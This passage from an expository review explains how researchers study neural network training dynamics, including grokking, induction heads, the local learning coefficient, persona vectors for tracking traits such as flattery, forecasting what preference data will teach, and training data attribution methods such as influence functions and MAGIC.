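The researchers could not have used restricted and excluded loss to follow the original run as it happened, because both depend on the key frequencies, which they found by analysing the finished network. Four runs with other random seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. This would work on a new run, but only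 for this task and only because someone has already discovered the algorithm. It still would not predict when the jump would happen. All five runs had finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, yet they grokked at different times, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory to predict when.

### Induction heads

Nobody has a complete algorithm for a large language model, but researchers have traced the formation of some of its parts. The best studied is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one, and induction heads use that information to continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

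This usually takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position. The second can then find a token that came after an earlier "Mrs" and copy it to the output. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in the training data.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to explain in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. It then rose to about 0.4 nats in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically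 gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window.

The changes in predictions fit this account. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better during the window at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". An induction head should also make the model worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and the model did get worse there.

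Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because they share a common cause. For example, the models may have been learning at this point to combine their layers, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form induction heads and never develops much in-context learning. The researchers gave each head direct access to information about the previous token, so that one layer was enough to form induction heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In a separate test, removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning.

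The evidence is weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They had no ablations of their full-scale models and only 15 checkpoints for each, so seeing two changes at the same time is less reason to think they are linked.

Later work has supported the basic link in controlled settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer had to choose a label by using examples in its input. It guessed between the two labels it had been shown until induction circuits formed, when its accuracy jumped to 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explained how long an induction head takes to form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all possible weights, and found in experiments that three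 dimensions account for the head's emergence. The time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input length makes it take roughly four times as long. No comparable formula exists for a full-sized language model.

What induction heads do can change after they form. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in synthetic tasks, in-context learning can appear and then fade as the network stores the answers in its weights instead. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that in language models, some induction heads later turn into heads that represent the task as a whole, and that these newer heads account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. An analysis of the finished model would not show that these heads began as induction heads, and a replay that stopped at 5 billion tokens would wrongly suggest that they remain induction heads.

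### Delaying the onset of syntax

Olsson and colleagues redesigned the network to change when a structure could form. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed the loss instead of the network. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link "nests" to "builds".

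The team trained BERT with three random seeds and tracked how well the attention heads matched the grammatical structure of sentences. They also tracked the model's score on BLiMP, a test in which it has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. In all three runs, the match with grammar jumped first and the BLiMP score began to climb soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000.

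It is tempting to conclude that the grammatical attention made the later ability possible. But when Chen and colleagues compared finished models from different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were no better at language. They therefore added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score | GLUE score (general language tasks) |
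|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was on throughout training, the BLiMP score never jumped. This supports a causal role for grammatical attention, and it is better evidence than an ablation of the finished model because the network had the whole run to adapt. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong for the test as a whole, because guessing would score 0.5 and the penalised models kept about 70% of the usual margin above that. The team also acknowledges that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it has lost. Rewarding grammatical attention instead of penalising it left the BLiMP score unchanged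 and made everything else worse.

The penalty's effect also depended on when the researchers lifted it, which would not be visible in a finished BERT. Under the penalty, the loss dropped earlier than usual, at around step 6,000, apparently because the model was learning some alternative strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before that point, grammatical attention still appeared and the model did slightly better than normal, although the advantage faded with longer training. If they lifted it much later, the usual jump in grammatical attention never happened. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models.

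### Jumps that depend on the measurement

The examples of grokking, induction heads and grammar all involve sudden changes, and some researchers doubt that such changes are real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many "emergent" abilities result from how people score them. They mainly addressed jumps between smaller and larger models, but the argument applies equally to earlier and later checkpoints.

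Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of full credit is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily during training, but its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. A score that gave partial credit would show no jump.

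This explains some reported jumps but not all. Chen and colleagues still found the two breaks when they repeated their analysis with continuous measures, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps. In grokking, the test loss also drops abruptly, even though loss gives partial credit.

Chen and colleagues place a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply, which they find by comparing the slope just before each point with the slope just after it. This method needs care because almost any curve has a sharpest bend, however gentle. Evidence of a jump comes from how sharp the bend is and whether it recurs at the same time in other runs, not merely from finding one.

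A sudden change in behaviour can also come from gradual changes inside the model. Restricted loss had been falling for thousands of epochs before the network grokked. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, many attention heads developed gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. A claim that something emerged suddenly is therefore incomplete unless the writer says which quantity jumped.

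Averaging, by contrast, can hide sudden changes. If a model acquires hundreds of small skills, each abruptly but at a different time, its average loss may fall smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to find such skills without specifying them in advance.

Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each example separately and calculates how much of each change in loss comes from movement in a particular direction through the space of weights. In the two-weight network from the previous section, with loss (ab − 2)², if both weights move from 1 to 1.1, each contributes its gradient times its movement to the change in loss, −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. This predicts a total fall of 0.4, close to the actual fall of 0.376. Kangaslahti and colleagues use combinations of weights instead of single ones, choosing directions in which the loss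 curves strongly, and add a correction for the curvature. They then group the examples whose losses fall at similar times along the same direction.

They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. One skill it needs is carrying a 1 to the next column. When the researchers grouped the examples by their ordinary loss curves, they could recover the position of each digit but not carrying. The purest group was only 51% carries, compared with 97% using POLCA. Thirty-six percent of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups from ordinary loss curves, changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

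The 97% is a best case, since it describes a single group and POLCA makes a separate set of groups for each direction. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers could define and check carrying independently. Skills in ordinary language are harder to check. In a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose these descriptions partly by reading examples from each group, and people who look for a pattern in a list of examples often find one.

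POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps, and few public runs of large models save checkpoints nearly that often.

### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can see what changed inside the model by using a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints at once. Looking for features in each checkpoint separately, for instance with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks internal activity down into many patterns that are each active only occasionally), would produce a different list for every checkpoint, with no reliable way to match the entries.

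*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study how language models learn that a verb must agree with its subject. The models were Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to over 90%.

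To see which features mattered and when, the team estimated what would happen at each checkpoint if a feature were switched off, and how far this would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They then divided each feature's total effect among the checkpoints. If switching a feature off had an effect of 0.3 at one checkpoint and 0.1 at each of two others, its shares would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These are some of their results for Pythia:

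| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model seems to rely on particular words and word endings. Later it relies more on general categories. Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as a gradual build-up of abstraction. That is plausible, but people wrote the descriptions after looking at the texts that activated each feature most. The shares also don't measure the size of the effect. Because a feature can have a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint and still have little effect there, the team concentrated on the ten features with the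 largest effects at each checkpoint.

The work also shows that a benchmark can miss much of what changes inside a model during training. OLMo's accuracy on subject-verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity on the same sentences kept changing until the run ended at 3 trillion.

### Would another run go the same way?

A replay shows only one run, and a different random seed might have produced a different history. The evidence suggests that the broad outline often repeats while the details vary. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the trigonometric algorithm, but they used different frequencies and learned it at different times. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other numbers of layers, amounts of data and moduli. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in the same window of training in models of many sizes.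 In language models more generally, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities tend to emerge at similar stages across seeds, but a few runs differ substantially from the rest.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the overall algorithm for a task stays fairly stable within a run and across model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the model at the wrong level. The statement may stop being true at the next checkpoint even though the model still does the task in the same way.

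Sometimes the learned algorithm itself varies from seed to seed. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which models that differed in this way also behaved differently on unusual inputs. Replaying a single run is most likely to mislead in these cases, and replaying several runs is most useful.

Saphra describes an example from her own research, in which she and her co-authors trained the same text classifier many times with different seeds. The finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. The runs seemed to be stuck in their clusters, though those in the worse one might just have been slower and would have joined the better one with more training. The team could not tell from the finished models, so they went back to the checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, which showed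 that runs could get stuck, although a few others moved to the better cluster.

Researchers can also find out when a run becomes committed to one outcome by starting several copies from the same checkpoint and giving each its own random order of examples. Frankle and colleagues did this in 2020, then measured the loss along a straight line between the final weights of two copies. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models are in the same valley of the loss. Copies started from an early checkpoint could end in different valleys, while those started later tended to end in the same one. Two models in the same valley can work differently inside, so researchers still have to compare their internals.

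## What can be explained while training is still running?

An explanation is more useful to developers during a training run than a year later, because they can still act on it. Saving everything does not produce an explanation, because the saved data still has to be interpreted. Saving OLMo 2 7B's weights after each of 100,000 steps, at 14 gigabytes per copy, would take up 1.4 petabytes.

A record of how each training example changed each weight is far bigger. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a write-up of experiments on toy language models, describes a record that filled 882 gigabytes for a model with 12.2 million weights, even though it left out the embedding layers, which hold most of the weights. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the researchers estimated 490 exabytes, or 350,000 times the 1.4 petabytes above. In practice, teams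 watch a few numbers that they can compute during the run.

### Detecting, forecasting and explaining

Such numbers can help a team detect that something has changed, forecast where the run is heading, or explain why. A team can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, OLMo 2 7B's how-to score rose from 4.74 to 7.10 between steps 93,000 and 187,000. A team that tested those checkpoints during the run would have detected the improvement. Extending the trend in a straight line would have forecast a score of about 16.4 at step 557,000, but the actual score was 8.39. Even a correct forecast would not have explained which data or internal changes caused the improvement.

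An explanation does not guarantee a forecast. Nanda and colleagues explained grokking in detail, using measures they could define only in hindsight, but they could not predict when a network would grok.

### Loss and gradient statistics

The signals that need the least extra computation are those the training program already produces. Nearly every team plots the loss on the training data, the loss on held-out text, and the overall size of the gradient, because a sudden spike in the loss or the gradient size can mean that the run is becoming unstable.

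These curves are averages, so they can hide large changes on small parts of the data. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97 on 99% of the held-out text and doubles to 4.00 on the remaining 1%, the average still falls, to 1.99. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds that held-out text usually comes from the same source as the training text. So the curve may also miss changes in how the model handles other kinds of input.

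More detailed statistics can help explain why progress has slowed. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* splits the gradient into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others. As language models stop improving, the two parts come to oppose each other, so reducing the loss along one increases it along the other. This partly explains the slowdown but doesn't identify what the model has failed to learn. Toolkits such as *TRACE* (2025) add measurements of the model's internal representations, which ordinary training logs leave out.

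### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two models can reach the same loss in different ways. One may have memorised its examples while the other found a general rule. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity, might tell them apart without anyone having to know in advance what either model has learned. Lau and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It builds on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

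The LLC describes how much room there is around a model's current weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC, written λ, measures how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the full formula has an extra logarithmic factor that disappears in simple cases. With a single weight w, the volume is just the width of an interval:

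| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | no limit | no limit | 0 |

The second bowl is steeper than the first and leaves less room, but the room shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is the same. Roughly, the LLC is half the number of directions that the data constrain. The network with loss (ab − 2)² has two weights, but moving along the curve ab = 2 doesn't change the loss, so its LLC there is 1/2 instead of 1.

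In Watanabe's theory, this count affects what a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner spreads its belief over all possible weights instead of following one path. After n examples it favours the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a tiny network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of them in a pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. Another arranges all six in a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The formula predicts the simpler pentagon up to about 445 examples and the hexagon beyond that, so a smooth increase in data produces a sudden change of solution. However, gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and the theory connecting the two is incomplete, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the LLC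 is useful for understanding real runs.

They also have to estimate it, since nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. The usual method starts from the checkpoint and lets the weights wander. Each step moves them against the gradient, adds random noise and pulls them back a little towards the start. The estimate is:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

The number nβ sets how strongly the loss limits the wandering. If the pull is weak, wandering in a bowl-shaped loss ½Sw² raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) for any curvature S, so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value.

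### Stages within a run

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. The curve had brief plateaus, which the team used to divide the run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Steps | What changed |
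|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. That could be an early warning, but only for someone who already knows what an induction head is.

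A second model, with about 50,000 weights, shows why it can be useful to track a signal other than the loss. It learned to continue a series of numerical examples. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, and the LLC fell over the same period. Standard measures of curvature showed no clear stage boundaries in this run.

This is good evidence that the LLC can detect changes, at least in small models. The explanations for those changes came from other measurements, which Hoogland and colleagues chose separately for each model. The LLC also did not forecast the stages. The team found the boundaries between them by smoothing the LLC curve from the completed run, and during a live run nobody can be sure that a plateau is a boundary until the curve starts moving again.

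The LLC is also slow to estimate. Training the language model took about 6 hours on one GPU, while estimating the LLC at all its checkpoints took about 200. For repeat runs, the team made fewer estimates per checkpoint and cut the estimation time to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for the training itself. The estimator also needs careful tuning, and settings that work at the end of a run may give very wrong values near the start. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size that kept the estimates stable varied by a factor of 300 between experiments.

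### Does the LLC work on larger models?

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so researchers have to check the estimates indirectly. A model with more room around its weights should tolerate coarser rounding. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision each checkpoint needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fits left out some checkpoints, and Urdshals and colleagues name two main limitations, the estimator's sensitivity to its settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

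A monitor would be more useful if it also showed which part of the model was changing. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B. They first identified which of its 144 attention heads and other components the model uses to match brackets, without using the LLC. They then compared the geometry around each component's weights with the effect of switching that component off.

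At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The team also tracked a simpler curvature measure over 154 checkpoints. Changes in a component's curvature typically had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect, but this was mostly because the whole model was changing at once. Comparing a component's curvature with the typical effect across the model gave almost the same figure, 0.50. The curvature measure can therefore suggest when Pythia-1B is changing, but it is much less informative about which components are involved.

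Ji and colleagues also found that, with standard settings, the usual LLC estimator moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimator was no longer sampling the model's immediate surroundings. When they kept the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the rest was typically about 0.03%. This weakens the case for doing the extra computation to estimate the LLC instead of measuring curvature, although the experiment covered only one model and one artificial task.

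### Reading the gradients

The LLC summarises the whole model or a component in one number. A more direct approach is to look at how each training example changes each weight, and the researchers made the 882-gigabyte record for this purpose. They kept only the largest changes at each step and, for each weight, looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused those changes. If several weights with such words belonged to the same neuron, they switched the neuron off to see whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

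One neuron's weights changed sharply when the training text contained "war". The model predicted "war" in 232 places with the neuron on, off or both, and switching the neuron off changed the prediction in 56% of them. This role was not apparent from the neuron's activity alone, so the gradients added information.

The method flagged 46 neurons and partly explained 23 of them, about 2% of the neurons of this type in the model. All 23 were in the last of the model's three layers, and the researchers could not interpret the changes to attention heads. Many of the explanations were weak. For example, switching off a neuron linked to sports changed only 14% of the predictions involving "season". The researchers also did the analysis after training ended, so the method has not yet produced a real-time explanation.

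### Persona vectors

A team may already know what it is worried about, for instance that fine-tuning will make a model flatter its users. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, track a trait of this kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to make one from a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure collects the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtracts the averages:

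persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector is (2, 0). Suppose the model's average activity on a fixed set of ordinary prompts is (1.2, 1) before fine-tuning and (2.0, 1) after 500 steps. It has moved 0.8 units in the direction of the trait, or 40% of the distance between the two averages. Measuring this shift takes very little computation, so a team can repeat it at every checkpoint.

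A team can use the same vector to screen training data by running the examples through the model and flagging those that produce activity pointing strongly towards the trait. These examples are the most likely to cause a shift.

One way to counteract the trait is to subtract the vector from the model's activity after training. The other is to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Post-Training* why adding it can work. If the added vector already makes the model flattering, training on flattering answers puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

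Persona vectors are useful for detecting changes in a model's traits and, when applied to data, for forecasting them, but they are less useful for explaining them. A rising flattery score shows that the model's activity increasingly resembles flattery, but not why the data had that effect. Persona vectors also give no warning about a trait for which nobody has made a vector.

### Forecasting what preference data will teach

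Bhalla and colleagues tried to find unwanted lessons without specifying them in advance. They worked between two stages of training, when a team can still change the next stage. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, had been through supervised fine-tuning, and the next stage was direct preference optimization on Dolci, a public dataset in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's activity, then groups features that tend to occur together. It also groups the pairs of answers by topic, ignoring which answer was chosen. For each topic, it measures how much more common a group of features is in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Suppose that for dangerous requests, refusals appear in 20% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones, a difference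 of −30 points. If the difference elsewhere is −2 points, the score is −28, and the method forecasts that training will make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

The team then ran the training and compared the model's answers before and after. The forecasts matched the actual changes closely, with an R² of 0.9. A second version of the method, which looked for effects specific to certain kinds of prompt, reached only 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may have been too little to produce a visible change. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, and the figures might be lower on unfamiliar prompts.

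The most important finding, which resembled the invented example, was that Dolci contained many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The model's score on separate safety tests fell after training. The prompt-specific version also correctly identified more flattery in answers about speculative physics and more links in answers on sensitive topics.

To change what the model learns, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with rewards. If π₀ is the model's original probability of giving an answer, r is the reward and β sets how far the model may move from where it started, the ideal trained model satisfies:

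new probability ∝ π₀ × exp(r / β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and one answer's reward is higher by 1. After training, the higher-reward answer is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other. If 0.8 of the difference comes from bold text and the team subtracts that part from the reward, the ratio drops to about 1.5, and the model can still learn from the remaining 0.2. This calculation assumes that the reward separates neatly into concepts, but real preferences may not.

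The team compared this correction with adding a vector during training, removing the relevant tokens from the training signal, and explicitly prompting for the unwanted trait during training but not afterwards. They tested the methods by planting traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the data. All four methods reduced the planted traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits like cheerfulness. For excessive formatting, which occurs in specific tokens, removing tokens and correcting the reward worked best.

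This is the strongest example here of a forecast made early enough to act on. It also explains part of the change, because each forecast can be traced to the pairs of answers behind it. It does not explain how the weights come to produce the new behaviour.

### Keeping up with the run

Signals that are easy to interpret usually require researchers to know what to measure. A persona vector requires a named trait, and recognising an induction circuit early depends on previous research into induction heads. The LLC requires no such knowledge, but when it changes, researchers still have to find out what changed in the model. The features in *Anatomy of Post-Training* are a compromise. Researchers do not have to choose them in advance, but the method can only forecast changes in patterns the autoencoder has already found.

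An instrument can also stop working as the model changes. In the two-number illustration, the trait lies along the first number. If further training moves it to the second, the persona vector's score will fall even though the model is as flattering as before. Making a new vector at each checkpoint solves this, but the team must then check whether the old and new scores are comparable. A signal also stops being reliable evidence if training rewards the model for looking good on it.

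Training also limits the time available for analysis. At the speed of Hoogland and colleagues' 6-hour run, the stage in which the previous-token heads began to form lasted about 14 minutes. Training a large model can take weeks or months, which leaves more time, but there is also much more to analyse. A finished model is easier to monitor in this respect because its weights stay the same.

A team can act before it has a full explanation. It can monitor a signal that takes little compute to measure, save a checkpoint when the signal changes, and let the run continue while people investigate. If they find a problem, the team can go back to the checkpoint, but it loses the computing time spent since then, which grows the longer the investigation takes.

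## Can a behaviour be traced back to the training data?

Suppose someone suspects that OLMo 2 7B tells users to jack up the car before loosening the wheel nuts because it was trained on a batch of bad car manuals. Retraining the model without the manuals would test this, but nobody can afford to retrain it separately for each document in the data.

Training data attribution methods try to estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training example contributed to a particular output, and give each example a score. They start from something the model has done and work back to the data, whereas persona vectors start from a trait someone has already named and can flag data that may cause it.

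### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Each training example pulls the weights in the direction that would lower its own loss, and when training has reached a minimum of the total loss, these pulls cancel out. If one example is removed, the remaining pulls move the weights until they cancel again. How far the weights move depends on the curvature of the loss, because where the loss curves steeply, a small movement is enough to restore the balance.

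With n training examples, removing example z shifts the weights by about

Δw ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures from the section on the edge of stability. To find the effect on an output q, we multiply this shift by the gradient of the loss on q:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The raised T means we multiply matching entries and add the products. If the result is positive, removing z would make the output less likely.

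We can check the formula on a model that has a single weight w and outputs w for every input. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number z is ½(w − z)². Training brings w to the mean, 4. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift w by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 actually brings w to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

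To see where the error comes from, we can fade the 10 out gradually instead of deleting it:

| Weight given to the 10 | True mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

The influence function measures how fast the mean moves when we first start reducing the weight of the 10, and extends that rate unchanged until the 10 is gone. But as the 10 loses weight, the other numbers make up more of the total, and the mean moves faster. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the error from removing one would be only about 0.1%, but it becomes large again when we remove many at once. If we remove a fifth of the data, the true shift in this model is 25% larger than the estimate.

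A local estimate can also miss redundancy. If two documents state the same fact, the model may still learn it when either one is removed, but it won't when both are. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, lists this among the weaknesses of influence functions.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note a further problem with neural networks: the formula assumes a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train networks that far, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. The usual fix is to adjust H so that it represents upward curvature in every direction, but this changes what the formula estimates.

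H is also far too big to store, since it would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Practical methods therefore approximate it or leave it out. EK-FAC builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, and TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. The crudest methods compare the two gradients without using H.

### The average run and the actual run

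Even a perfect score is the answer to a specific question, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse two such questions. A developer choosing data for the next model wants to know what would change, on average, if she reshuffled the data and retrained without certain documents. Someone investigating a mistake wants to know how a document affected this particular model, given its seed and data order.

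The answers can be very different. Suppose the model is trained on the same four numbers, but only once on each. It starts at w = 0, and with a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves w halfway to the current number.

| Order of the data | Final w | Final w without the 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6.063 | 2.125 | 3.938 |
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 2.750 | 2.125 | 0.625 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 3.750 | 1.750 | 2.000 |

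The 10 has about six times as much influence when it comes last as when it comes first. Biderman and colleagues say that later data also have more influence in real training. The average of 2 is right for the developer but badly wrong for either run.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes the same distinction by splitting the error of an attribution method into two parts. A better method can reduce the first part. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method can explain it by the choice of data. To remove it, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and estimate how that one run would have gone with some examples missing. Repeating a perfect version of this estimate over enough seeds would also give the average across runs, but the average alone is not enough to work out what happened in a single run.

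### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, address the average question. Researchers train many models, each on a random part of the data, and record how each one handles the output of interest. They then fit a linear formula with one coefficient per training example. The method's great strength is that these coefficients come from actual retraining, but this takes too much compute for large language models.

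TRAK (Park et al., 2023) needs far fewer models. It computes a gradient for each example, compresses the gradients by random projection, applies an approximate curvature correction, and can average the results over several trained models.

The standard test for such methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and measure how the loss on a test example changes. They repeat this for many random parts and compare the changes with the method's predictions. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 means the method ranks all the removals correctly and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

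Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, applies to the actual run. It works backwards from the last training step to the first and calculates exactly how the final loss on a test example depends on the weight of each training example at each step. In the toy run that began with the 10, the first step moved w by 5 and each of the next three steps halved what was left of that movement, leaving the 0.625 in the table.

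They tested it on three models:

- For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the LDS was 0.96 with 1% of the data removed, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.
- For a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it was also close to 1 for small removals.
- For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Here the researchers attributed only the fine-tuning, which they did with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

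The comparison is slightly unfair to TRAK, because TRAK estimates the average run and the test used one fixed run. MAGIC's figures are still impressive. They fall when more of the data is removed, for example 20%, because MAGIC is also a straight-line estimate, which has the right slope but can't follow the curve of the true response.

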